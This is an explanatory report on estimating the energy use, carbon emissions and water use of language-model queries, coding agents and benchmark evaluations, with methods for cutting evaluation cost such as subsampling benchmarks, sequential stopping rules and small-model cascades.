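Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived such rates from an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4o uses 40 Wh to read a prompt of about 100,000 tokens and write about 530. Couch assumed that the energy of each kind of token is proportional to Anthropic's price for it, so that an output token uses five times as much as an input token. If a million input tokens use *e* watt-hours, then

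40 = 0.1 × *e* + 0.00053 × 5*e*

which gives *e* ≈ 390 Wh. A million output tokens then use 1,950 Wh. Storing a million tokens in the cache uses about 490 Wh, and reading them back uses 39.

Couch calls the assumption "pretty silly", since the ratio between output and input changes with the length of the prompt. The same calculation gives about 200 Wh per million input tokens using Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token prompt, and 110 Wh using its estimate for a short one. Couch used the highest rates because coding sessions often come close to the model's maximum context length.

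At these rates, Couch's median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used 41 Wh for 24 requests and 592,000 tokens. A median day used 1,300 Wh. The average was 0.075 kWh per dollar, half of Wickham's corrected figure.

Couch also checked the estimate against company-wide figures. Anthropic's revenue was then about $10 billion a year. At 0.075 kWh per dollar of revenue, serving customers would take about 85 megawatts. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it took more than 80. The agreement makes a tenfold error unlikely, but it can't confirm the rates for each kind of token.

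### What agents spend on re-reading

In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, applied several sets of rates to eight weeks of his own Claude Code logs to estimate energy use. He had typed 1,138 prompts, which the agent turned into more than 14,000 requests, processing 3.2 billion tokens. The central estimate is 170 kWh, or 3.0 kWh a day, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9 kWh a day. The heaviest day used about 11 kWh.

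Multiplying the 1,138 prompts by a published energy figure for a chat prompt would have given about 0.3 kWh for the eight weeks. Hausfather estimates that each agent prompt used roughly 600 times as much energy as a median chat prompt. This is much higher than CLEER's factor of 27, partly because CLEER compares whole sessions, and a chat session can contain several prompts. Hausfather is also an unusually heavy user, whose median session processed around ten million tokens.

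About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cache reads, in which the agent reread its own history at each step, and only 0.4% were output. The total energy therefore depends on how much a cached token uses, which nobody outside the providers knows. Hausfather assumed 10% of the energy of a fresh input token, with a lower bound of 1% and an upper bound of 25%.

The published totals fit a straight line almost exactly:

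Energy in kWh = 59 + 1,083 × *c*

where *c* is the energy of a cached token as a fraction of a fresh one. The 59 kWh cover everything except cache reads.

| Energy of a cached token, relative to fresh input | Total for eight weeks | Share spent re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 kWh | 15% |
| 2.5% | 86 kWh | 31% |
| 10% | 167 kWh | 65% |
| 25% | 330 kWh | 82% |

Hausfather takes the 10% from Anthropic's prices, as Couch does. But Anthropic now charges 2.5% of the input price for cache reads on Fable 5.2. Using that ratio for energy would halve the estimate, though a lower price is not evidence that the chips use less energy.

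A single percentage also describes the physics poorly, because the model still has to read the stored numbers for the whole history for every output token. A step that writes 1,000 tokens after a long history uses far more energy than one that writes ten, even though the log shows the same number of cache reads. Long histories also leave room for fewer requests at once. Oviedo and colleagues cite this, along with the extra tokens, as a reason why agentic queries use over ten times as much energy as ordinary ones.

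Dividing each estimate by its tokens separates the effect of the method from the amount of work:

| Use | Tokens | Energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Hausfather, median session | about 10 million | about 600 Wh | 60 |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
| Wickham, six months, corrected | 6.0 billion | 610 kWh | 101 |

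Hausfather's median session used 15 times as much energy as Couch's because it processed about 17 times as many tokens. The similarity of their rates is only weak evidence that either is right, because both assume the 10% ratio and Hausfather tried Couch's rates as one of several sets. Wickham's rate is a more independent check because it comes from a server's power and speed. It is for a different model, and is higher than theirs by a factor of less than two.

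### From a usage log to an energy range

A researcher with a log from a coding agent or an API can get a rough range in five steps:

1. **Count each request once.** Add up fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output separately for each model. Claude Code repeats the same usage record on several lines of its log, and Hausfather found that adding up every line overstates the tokens by a factor of about 2.2.
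2. **Include any sub-agents.** An agent can hand part of a task to another model. In the sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyses, 82 of the 106 records of such handovers did not name the model.
3. **Check the tokens against the money.** Multiply the totals by the list prices and compare the result with the bill. Couch estimated $481 for a month of use this way, within a dollar of what a separate cost-tracking tool reported.
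4. **Apply low and high rates.** For long sessions on a large model, Couch's rates for 10,000-token and 100,000-token prompts are a reasonable pair, with cache reads at 1% of the low input rate and 25% of the high one. For a light model, dividing the results by four follows CLEER's average gap between tiers.
5. **Compare with the bill.** Multiply the dollars by 0.075 and 0.15 kWh. If the answer falls far outside the range, look for a counting error or an unusual price.

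For example, the 100-step agent task priced earlier on Fable 5.2 has 5 million input tokens. The provider stores 99,500 of them in the cache and reads the other 4.9 million back from it.

| | Tokens | Low rate, Wh per million | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 99,500 | 250 | 490 | 490 |
| Cache reads | 4.9 million | 2 | 39 | 98 |
| Output | 30,000 | 990 | 1,950 | 1,950 |
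| Energy for the task | | 64 Wh | 298 Wh | 588 Wh |

The task cost $3.18. At 0.075 to 0.15 kWh per dollar, that gives 240 to 480 Wh, which is inside the range. Fable 5.2's true energy use could still lie outside that range, because all the rates are based on estimates for other models.

The example study has short prompts and no long history, so Couch's short-prompt rates make a better lower limit. They give 2.8 kWh for a reasoning pass, and the highest rates give 9.9 kWh. Microsoft's 7 kWh for answers of the same length falls between the two.

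A much narrower range than these is suspect, because it may reflect the formula more than the servers. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* estimates that one set of coding sessions uses 105.0 kWh if 16 requests share each batch, and 102.4 kWh if 64 do. The difference is only 2.4% because batch size affects only one part of that model. Chung and colleagues measured a 28% drop in energy per token on a real chip when batch size rose fourfold, from 128 requests to 512.

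## Carbon, water and the industry's total

Turning an energy estimate into a carbon estimate takes one multiplication and one addition:

Carbon = energy × grid intensity + a share of the emissions from making the hardware

Grid intensity is the carbon dioxide that power plants emit for each kilowatt-hour they supply, usually measured in grams. Most figures also include other greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The ten reasoning runs of the example study use about 100 kWh, which has already been multiplied by PUE to include the building's overhead.

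### Location-based and market-based carbon

A location-based figure uses the average mix of power plants on the grid where the servers run. A market-based figure subtracts the clean power the company has bought by contract.

Location-based and market-based emission factors can differ severalfold. Elsworth and colleagues report that the grids supplying Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 g of CO2e per kWh in 2024. Subtracting 251 g for Google's electricity contracts gives a market-based factor of 94 g. At that rate, the 0.24 Wh used by a median Gemini prompt emits 0.023 g. Making the hardware adds 0.010 g, for a published total of 0.03 g. With the location-based factor, the total including hardware is 0.093 g, about three times as much.

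Market-based counting credits companies for helping to finance clean power plants. But a company can report low emissions while gas plants near its data centre burn more gas, because the solar farm it pays for may be on another grid or produce nothing at night, when the servers are still running. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) recommends location-based counting for the whole industry.

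Alex de Vries-Gao, who made the old 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT, objected that Google looked only at market-based emissions, according to Analytics Insight's *Google's New Study Claims Gemini AI is Eco-Friendly*. Google's headline figure is market-based, but the paper also gives the location-based factor, so readers can convert it. Using market-based emissions barely affects Google's claim of rapid progress. Those emissions fell 44-fold per prompt in a year, and the part from electricity would still have fallen about 35-fold with location-based factors, because nearly all of the drop came from using less energy.

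### Carbon from the example study

Google's 0.03 g for 0.24 Wh works out at 125 g per kWh, including hardware. The US grid averages about 348 g per kWh, almost the same as Google's location-based factor. Sustainable AI Group's CLEER dashboard uses the highest of the three rates, 640 g per kWh, because it assumes by default that the data centre burns gas on site.

| Rate | Grams per kWh | Ten runs, short answers (7.3 kWh) | Ten runs, reasoning answers (100 kWh) |
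|---|---|---|---|
| Google's published result | 125 | 0.9 kg | 13 kg |
| Average US grid | 348 | 2.5 kg | 35 kg |
| Gas on site | 640 | 4.7 kg | 64 kg |

The last two rows leave out hardware emissions. Adding them at Google's rate of about 42 g per kWh would raise the reasoning totals to 39 and 68 kg.

The carbon estimate is uncertain because both the energy used and the emissions per kWh are uncertain. Energy estimates for the ten reasoning runs range from 28 to 280 kWh. The lowest energy estimate and emission rate together give 3.5 kg, and the highest give 180 kg.

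Customers usually can't tell which rate applies to a closed model. Anthropic has never published any energy or emissions data, according to *BRIEFING* (Joshi, 2026), a summary of the evidence on AI's climate impact. Joshi cites one analyst's estimate, based on Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, that a fossil-fuelled site in Memphis serves half of Anthropic's queries. If the other half ran on the average US grid, the example study would emit about 49 kg on a Claude model. This figure is only as reliable as the analyst's estimate, but it suggests that 640 g is a sensible upper value for Claude.

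### The same request in four places

Berget AI, a Swedish company that hosts open-weight models, calculates emissions for each request on its own servers. It developed its open-source method with the Stockholm Environment Institute and two non-profits, WattTime and Klimatkollen. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) applies the method to a typical Kimi K3 request of 5,000 input tokens and 387 output tokens, on identical hardware in four places. The last column applies the same grid intensities to the example study.

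| Place | Grid, grams per kWh | One Kimi K3 request, with hardware | 100 kWh, electricity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 8 | 0.38 g | 0.8 kg |
| Ireland | 224 | 1.6 g | 22 kg |
| Germany | 337 | 2.5 g | 34 kg |
| Texas | 333 | 3.2 g | 33 kg |

Electricity in Texas emits about 42 times as much per kWh as in Sweden, but the request emits only 8.5 times as much, because making the hardware adds about a third of a gram in both places. That is 89% of the total on Sweden's cleaner grid and 10% in Texas. Berget AI counts about 1,000 kg of carbon dioxide for making each new data-centre GPU and none for a refurbished one.

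The Texas and German grids have almost the same carbon intensity, but the Texas request emits 28% more, probably because cooling takes more energy there. Berget AI uses a PUE of about 1.15 for Nordic sites cooled by outside air, and up to 1.8 for hot climates.

Each request uses about 4 Wh, more than ten times the median for a short answer in Microsoft's study. Kimi K3 is much larger than the models in that study, the prompt is ten times longer, and a small host's servers may be less busy. An Nvidia B300, the chip in these calculations, draws 236 W even when idle.

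The gap between Sweden and Texas could shrink if emissions were calculated differently. These figures use each grid's average emissions, but a new data centre adds demand, and the plants that meet it may be dirtier than average. If a Swedish data centre uses hydropower that Sweden would otherwise have exported, a neighbouring country may burn more gas. Marginal emission rates are meant to capture this effect. In October 2026 Berget AI planned to add them to its calculator and warned that they could significantly change the result for Sweden. Berget AI also sells hosting in Sweden, so it benefits commercially from the comparison based on averages.

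### Water at the data centre and at the power plant

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. Power plants that boil water to drive turbines also evaporate some of it when they cool the steam. A full count needs both:

Water = server energy × cooling water per kWh + total energy × power-plant water per kWh

Elsworth and colleagues count only the first part. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres of water per kWh of server energy, and the servers use about 0.22 Wh of the prompt's 0.24 Wh, so the prompt consumes 0.26 mL, or five drops. Consumed water evaporates, and Google returns about a fifth of the water it withdraws.

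At Google's rate, the ten reasoning runs would consume about 105 litres of water on site. They would consume none at a Nordic data centre cooled by outside air, and up to about 200 litres in a hot climate, at Berget AI's upper figure of 2 litres per kWh. Google cools with water partly to reduce its energy overhead, so saving water can increase electricity use. Each litre also matters more where water is scarce, and Google says its new data centres in such places will normally use air cooling.

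The second part depends on the type of power plant. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water to run, while coal, gas and nuclear plants can need a lot. For every litre of water the plants consume per kWh, Google's prompt uses another 0.24 mL and the example study another 100 litres. If they consumed 2 litres per kWh, the total would be 0.74 mL for the prompt and about 305 litres for the study.

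#### The objection to five drops

Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside, objected that Google had left out the water used to produce electricity, which he said is much more than the water used to cool the servers (Analytics Insight). PC Gamer's *'They're just hiding the critical information'* takes its title from what Ren told The Verge, and Mukherjee (2026) was still repeating the criticism in November 2026 in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

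Google's paper limits its boundary to energy use under the company's operational control, which excludes power plants on the public grid. That is a reason for Google to manage its cooling separately, but it doesn't justify users ignoring the water those plants use. The paper goes outside this boundary for carbon and counts the plants' emissions. It gives no power-plant factor for water, so readers can't correct the water figure themselves as they can the carbon figure.

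Masley, a blogger who defends chatbots against environmental criticism, replies in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that coverage like The Verge's reinforces a false belief that prompting adds significantly to a person's water footprint. Ren's and Masley's claims are compatible. Even if power plants consumed 10 litres per kWh, Google's prompt would use 2.7 mL of water, or about half a teaspoon, which is ten times the published figure but still very little.

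#### Five drops or three tablespoons

Mistral AI reports that a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, uses 45 mL of water, which is 173 times Google's figure. It reports a carbon footprint of 1.14 g, which is 38 times Google's.

| | Google | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median Gemini prompt, length not published | Answer of 400 tokens |
| Method | Measured energy, then average factors | Life-cycle assessment |
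| Water counted | Cooling on site | The whole supply chain |
| Carbon from electricity | Market-based | Location-based |
| Hardware | Carbon only | Carbon, water and materials |

A life-cycle assessment follows a product from raw materials to use. Mistral AI carried out its assessment with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it.

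Power-plant water alone can't explain the gap. The plants would have to consume about 186 litres per kWh to bring the water use of Google's 0.24 Wh prompt up to 45 mL. Mistral's answer must also have used more energy. On a location-based count, its carbon is about 12 times Google's 0.093 g. If carbon is a fair guide to energy, the remaining difference in water use is a factor of about 14, mainly due to the wider boundary for water. This split is rough because the two companies' grids and hardware differ.

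Timing could account for much of the difference in energy. Google's median prompt used 33 times as much energy in May 2024 as in May 2025. With the same cooling water per kWh, the 2024 prompt would have consumed 8.6 mL of water by Google's narrow method. Model size matters too. Mistral AI found that a model's impact per token is roughly proportional to its size, and Google sends many prompts to small models.

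Mistral AI calls its study a first approximation. Nobody had published a reliable inventory of what goes into making a GPU, so the company had to estimate the impact of manufacturing, which is a significant part of the total.

At Mistral's rates, generating the 50 million output tokens of ten reasoning runs would emit about 140 kg of CO2e and consume 5,600 litres of water, compared with 13 kg and 105 litres at Google's. A researcher who reports either estimate should state its boundary.

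### Data centres as a whole

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2025, a little over 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency's summary of its April 2026 report. Their use grew 17% during the year, and the agency expects it to reach 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world demand.

AI's share is harder to estimate because many data centres run AI alongside other software. The agency reports separately on AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of GPUs or similar chips. Their electricity use rose 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030. That implies they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the total for all data centres. Their share would be nearly half by 2030.

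Although investment is booming, these projections have stayed close to the agency's 2025 ones because shortages of memory chips, turbines and grid connections limit how fast companies can build. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the main scenarios for the whole energy system also changed little in the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November after a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted energy supplies.

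The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be about 2% of the electricity sector's total. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. Dividing this by the 485 TWh of electricity that data centres use gives about 360 g per kWh, close to the US average in the example study.

### Training and serving

Google and Berget AI leave training out of their per-request figures. Berget AI does so because companies' own figures for training vary by 50% in either direction. Another reason to leave it out is that one more query doesn't cause any more training. But companies train models because they expect people to use them, so an estimate of AI's full footprint has to include training.

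Mistral AI reports that its Large 2 model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281 million litres of water after training and 18 months of use. It doesn't divide these totals between training and serving, but its figures for a single answer limit how much serving could have emitted. One answer emits 1.14 g and consumes 45 mL of water, or about 25 g per litre. If that ratio stayed about the same, serving could have emitted at most about 7,100 tonnes, even if it had consumed all the water. At least 13,300 tonnes, or 65% of the emissions, must then have come from training and other development.

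The water total is also enough for at most 6.2 billion answers of 400 tokens. Divided among that many answers, the 13,300 tonnes adds 2.1 g to each, nearly twice the 1.14 g for the answer itself. With ten times as many answers, it would add 0.2 g. Training therefore adds the most per answer when few people use a model or a company soon replaces it.

The agency finds that serving now uses more energy than training across AI as a whole, though individual companies may differ. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more on training than on serving in 2025, but spending on chips is only a rough guide to electricity use. Anthropic has since grown so fast that serving has probably overtaken training there too.

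### Small for one person, large in total

People who play down AI's footprint compare it with the rest of a person's footprint. Joshi, who takes the opposite view, offers a useful comparison by equating 6 million tonnes a year with 1.8 million fossil-fuelled cars. That is 3.3 tonnes a year per car, or about 9 kg a day.

| Activity | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| 100 median Gemini prompts a day for a year, location-based | 3.4 kg |
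| Example study, ten reasoning runs, average US grid | 35 kg |
| Heavy use of a coding agent for a year, average US grid | 380 kg |
| Heating a home with 10,000 kWh of gas for a year | about 2,000 kg |
| Driving a car for a year | 3,300 kg |

A hundred prompts a day produce about 0.1% of a car's emissions. The example study emits about as much as four days of driving. People can therefore cut their own emissions more by changing how they travel or heat their homes than by sending fewer prompts.

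Emissions from heavy agent use are more significant. The 380 kg, based on Hausfather's estimate that his own coding agent uses 3 kWh a day, is 11% of the car's emissions. If on-site gas supplied the electricity, the figure would be about 700 kg, or 21%.

The case on the other side is about growth and where the power comes from. Joshi argues that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation, and gives this evidence about new supply:

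- A selection of major US data-centre projects is buying 70% fossil power, 15% partly fossil grid power and 15% renewable power.
- Fossil fuels' share of the potential generation waiting to connect to the US grid rose from 26% in August 2024 to 51% in August 2026, as proposed gas plants tripled.
- Anthropic agreed in November 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of fossil-fuelled generators, which would emit about 6 million tonnes a year.
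- Anthropic's planned data centres could emit nearly 20 million tonnes a year.

The third figure is plausible. At 640 g per kWh, 1.7 gigawatts of generators would emit 6 million tonnes if they ran at about 63% of capacity. The IEA estimates that data centres with their own gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than they use, so the plants would run at 59% to 77% of capacity.

The aviation comparison is much less certain. International flights emit roughly half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about three times the emissions implied by the IEA's figures for the electricity used by all data centres, of which AI is only a part. Counting emissions from construction and chip-making would narrow the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it. The evidence on new supply also has limits. The US projects are a selection, and many plants that join a grid queue are never built.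 Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building.

But Joshi's concern about gas doesn't depend on the comparison with aviation. The IEA expects about 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If they ran two thirds of the time and emitted 640 g per kWh, they would emit 56 to 101 million tonnes a year, or between a third and more than half of what all data centres emit now. Data centres already accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

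Both positions can be true because a small amount per person becomes a large one when a billion people use AI. But ordinary chats add up to far less than the industry's total. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. AI-focused data centres use 150 TWh a year, or 150 kWh for each of a billion users, while ten median Gemini prompts a day use 0.9 kWh a year.

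The other 149 kWh must go to training, agents, video, automated use by businesses and prompts that use far more energy than the median. No large AI company has published the breakdown. The footprint of a typical prompt is therefore good evidence about whether a person should feel guilty for using a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to whether a region needs another gas plant.

### When use grows faster than efficiency

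The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025, so the amount of work must have grown faster than the energy per task fell.

Major providers reported that their active users tripled over about the same period. If electricity use rose 1.5-fold, then electricity per user fell by half. With a tenfold gain in efficiency and no change in habits, it would have fallen to a tenth. On these rough figures, which include training, the computing done per user grew about fivefold, through more queries or harder ones. Reasoning and agents can easily make queries harder, since one such task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

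In a stronger version of this, called the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency makes a task cheaper and people do so much more of it that total resource use rises. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal in this way. The IEA's figures show that use has grown faster than efficiency has improved, but not how much of that growth efficiency caused, because the models also became more capable and people might have wanted more of them at the old cost.

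In the short run, the industry's electricity use depends on how many chips it has installed and how busy they are. When chips are scarce, a researcher who sends 1,000 queries instead of 10,000 may barely change total emissions that week, because the provider can give the freed chips to another customer. Over several years, lower demand leads companies to order fewer chips and build fewer power plants, unless the savings attract new uses.

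## How to cut the cost without losing the result

A researcher can cut the cost by asking fewer questions, running each fewer times, generating fewer tokens or using a cheaper model. The table shows the effect of some of these cuts, applied one at a time, on ten reasoning runs of the example study on Fable 5.2, which cost $2,040 at full price.

| Change | New cost | Money saved | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
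| 250 questions instead of 1,000 | $510 | 75% | 75% |
| Three runs instead of ten | $612 | 70% | 70% |
| Answers half as long | $1,040 | 49% | about half |
| Small model first, 30% of questions passed on | $638 | 69% | roughly 45% |
| Batch discount | $1,020 | 50% | unknown, probably little |
| Caching the prompt | $2,006 | 2% | very little |

Most of these savings multiply. Three runs with answers half as long, sent as a batch, would cost $156.

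### Fewer questions

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated a model's score on the whole exam from 100 questions, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error exceeded 4 points for only one of 99 models, a very weak one. The method borrows item response theory from school testing:

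1. Collect the right and wrong answers that hundreds of earlier models gave to every question.
2. Fit a formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly, 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* · *θ* + *β*)), where *θ* describes the model's abilities, *α* the abilities that the question calls for, and *β* its difficulty.
3. Sort the questions into 100 groups with similar *α* and *β*, and keep the most typical question from each.
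4. Run the new model on those 100, estimate its *θ*, and predict its answers to the rest.

A random sample would have been less accurate. If the true score is 60%, the average error with 100 random questions is about 3.9 points, and it takes 380 random questions to bring it down to 2. Careful selection therefore cuts the number of questions by a factor of nearly four. Random sampling alone would achieve the rest of the 140-fold saving, because 14,000 questions are far more than such a rough estimate needs. An error of 2 points is still too large to separate two models whose scores differ by one point.

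Model rankings stay roughly the same after even deeper cuts. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, the Stanford collection of tests that cost up to $10,926 per model. According to HELM's *Efficient Benchmarking*, running 20 examples per test uses a 200th of the computation and places a model within four ranks of its true position. Running 1,000 examples per test uses a quarter of the computation and places the model within one rank, which matches the precision of the full benchmark.

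Perlitz and colleagues turned this into a procedure, Flash-HELM. It runs every model on 20 examples per test, then runs only the models that might rank near the top on 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all the examples. The 100- to 200-fold savings therefore apply to weaker models, while a contender for first place may still need the full benchmark. They recommend dropping examples rather than whole tests, because the choice of tests affects the ranking much more. They also found that removing one weak model from HELM could swap the top two models, so the top ranking was unreliable even with the full benchmark.

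Agent benchmarks can be shrunk much less, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 according to Hugging Face. One reason is that they are already small. A hundred questions is a tiny fraction of MMLU, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's version of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 tasks. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, so patterns in earlier agents' results apply less well to new agents.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to distinguish between agents. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and kept the ranking largely intact, but predictions of the agents' scores became much less reliable when the new agents differed from the old ones. The rule also requires first running five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and it fails on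 SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks fall in the 30% to 70% range.

The number of tasks needed also depends on the benchmark and the decision being made. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that comparing agents took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld but 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, more than a quarter of the comparisons were still unresolved after 95% of the tasks. Running 35% of the tasks was enough to decide whether the agents differed by at least 10 points.

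These methods all need results from earlier models, and their accuracy depends on how many results they have. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predicted scores more accurately than earlier methods using results from 30 models, but their selection method did poorly with very few. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a nearly random selection did best when there were only five earlier models. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers and concluded that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark. Random sampling can match the more complex methods when a new model is much stronger than the old ones.

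A researcher who has just written 1,000 new questions has no earlier results to guide the selection, but can draw a random sample, preferably one that keeps each topic's share of the full set. Running 250 of the questions once on Fable 5.2 would cost $51 instead of $204 and double the margin of error, from ±3 points to ±6. That is precise enough to discard a bad prompt before paying for the full set.

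### Fewer runs

A pilot of two or three runs on 100 questions shows whether more runs are worth buying and gives the average answer length needed to estimate the budget. If the model's results almost never change between runs, one run of the full study is enough.

The researcher can also check the results as they come in and stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough, but the usual formula for the interval isn't safe for this. If a model gets its first five questions right, the estimated variance is zero and the interval has no width. If the true score is 60%, the first five results are all right or all wrong about 9% of the time, and a program that relied on the formula alone would stop there. Comparisons have the same problem. If two models are equally good, checking for a difference ten times at the usual 5% level finds a false one about 19% of the time.

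A confidence sequence solves this by making every interval somewhat wider, so that the chance that even one of them misses the true score stays below 5%, however many checks there are. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this kind of interval for anyone who checks the uncertainty after each query. *CELEUS* (2026) tested a related method, stopping when the interval was 5 points wide. On every dataset, fewer than 5% of the intervals missed the full-benchmark score.

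*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) reports an 80% cut in computation on a leaderboard of models that handle both images and text. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports savings of 57% to 97% with a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, while scores moved by only 0.6 points on average. The tool stops when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking.

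Pilditch measured those savings against a generous plan of ten runs on each of 200 questions, or 2,000 queries. For right-or-wrong answers, the tool stopped after roughly 320 to 820 queries, or 1.6 to 4.1 per question. A single run of each question would have used only 200. Stopping rules therefore save the most for researchers who would otherwise have chosen many runs out of caution.

Rare behaviour needs more care, because a long series of failures makes the estimated success rate look more precise than it is. When the rate falls below 1%, Pilditch's tool multiplies the width of the interval by five, so sampling continues for longer.

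Comparing two very similar models may take nearly the whole benchmark, so the final bill is hard to predict. For people with a fixed grant, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that chooses runs at random within a strict spending limit. It still gives a valid interval, though the width depends on how many runs the budget covers. Checking results after every answer rules out the batch discount, since a batch can take up to a day, but checking after each block of 250 questions keeps it.

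Every query that a researcher doesn't send saves its full share of energy as well as money.

### Fewer tokens

It is worth shortening the model's output rather than the prompt. Asking for a label instead of a paragraph reduces both the price and the energy use, provided that the model doesn't also generate long hidden reasoning.

Lowering the effort setting is the most direct way to reduce hidden reasoning. How much quality this loses depends on the task, so a trial on 100 questions at two settings is worthwhile. Tightly capping output works less well, because the model can use up the whole allowance on reasoning before it gives any answer.

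Input costs are worth cutting when the same long instructions go out thousands of times. The cache works only on text that matches from the beginning of the prompt, so the instructions should come first and the item to be judged last. Suppose a political scientist sends a 2,000-token codebook with each of 10,000 articles. On Fable 5.2, the codebook costs $160 in total at full price and about $4 from the cache. If the article came first, every prompt would start differently and the cache would save nothing. *Reproducibility and cost*, the guide to LLMR, a research package for the R programming language, notes that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Gemini cache long prompt openings automatically, while Anthropic's customers have to ask for it.

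Caching saves some energy because the chips skip work they have already done, but usually much less than the discount suggests.

The batch discount lowers the price, but the provider still generates every token. The work may use less extra electricity than usual if it moves to quieter hours and runs on machines that would otherwise have drawn power while idle. Providers don't publish the difference. Carbon emissions could rise or fall, since a quiet hour at night may be windy but has no solar power.

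### A small model first

In a cascade, a small model handles every item and passes the uncertain ones to a large model:

Cost per item = small model's cost + share passed on × large model's cost

A reasoning answer costs about a quarter of a cent on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 20.4 cents on Fable 5.2. If every item goes to Haiku first and 30% then go on to Fable, the average is 6.4 cents per item. The energy saving is smaller because heavy models use only about four times as much energy as light ones, by the Sustainable AI Group's estimates, while Fable costs about 80 times as much as Haiku.

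A cascade can save money while using more energy. A common way to find uncertain items is to run the small model five times on each item and pass those where its answers disagree to the large model. With 30% passed on, this costs 7.4 cents per item, 64% less than using Fable for everything. But each small-model answer uses a quarter of the energy of a large-model answer, so five use 1.25 times the energy of one large-model answer, and the items passed on add another 0.3. The total is 55% more energy than sending everything to the large model once.

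The results suffer when the small model is confidently wrong, because nobody checks those items. Ling and colleagues describe a remedy from automated grading, in which a cheap judge scores everything and people check a small sample. The same method works with a large model as the checker:

Corrected result = cheap result on all items + average of (careful label − cheap label) on the checked sample

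Suppose Haiku labels 30% of 10,000 articles as mentioning immigration. In a random sample of 500 of those articles, the careful labels give a share 4 percentage points lower than Haiku's, so the corrected estimate is 26%. If the two sets of labels disagree on 10% of articles, the margin of error is about ±2.7 points. Using the 500 careful labels alone would give a margin of ±3.7 points, and reducing that to ±2.7 would take almost twice as many careful labels.

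A cascade doesn't help when measuring the large model itself, because that model has to answer the questions, but it can still reduce the cost of grading the answers.

### Running an open model on one's own machine

A desktop computer can use more energy per answer than ChatGPT, even though it draws little power, because it serves only one person. Adolf used Apple's measurements of a Mac Studio running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The machine peaks at about 300 watts and generates 19.7 tokens a second, so each token takes at most 15 joules. A 500-token answer therefore takes up to 2 Wh, about six times OpenAI's figure for an average ChatGPT query.

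The gap is wider for models of similar size. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.31 joules per token for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a busy data-centre GPU, so the desktop uses up to 50 to 100 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the desktop figure uses peak power, the data-centre figure counts only the GPU, and Adolf expects that storing the weights in a more compact format would cut the desktop's energy use three- to fourfold. Most of the gap remains because the desktop has no requests from other users to batch with its own.

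A research group with its own GPUs can recover much of this by queuing its questions and processing them together. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that vLLM, a program designed to pack many requests onto a chip, used 38% to 73% less GPU energy than basic software on three sets of real requests. Settings that make a model faster don't always save energy. Splitting a small model across four GPUs cut response time by 61% but raised energy use by 55%. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, reduced energy use by up to 29% with small batches but increased it by 26% with a batch of 128.

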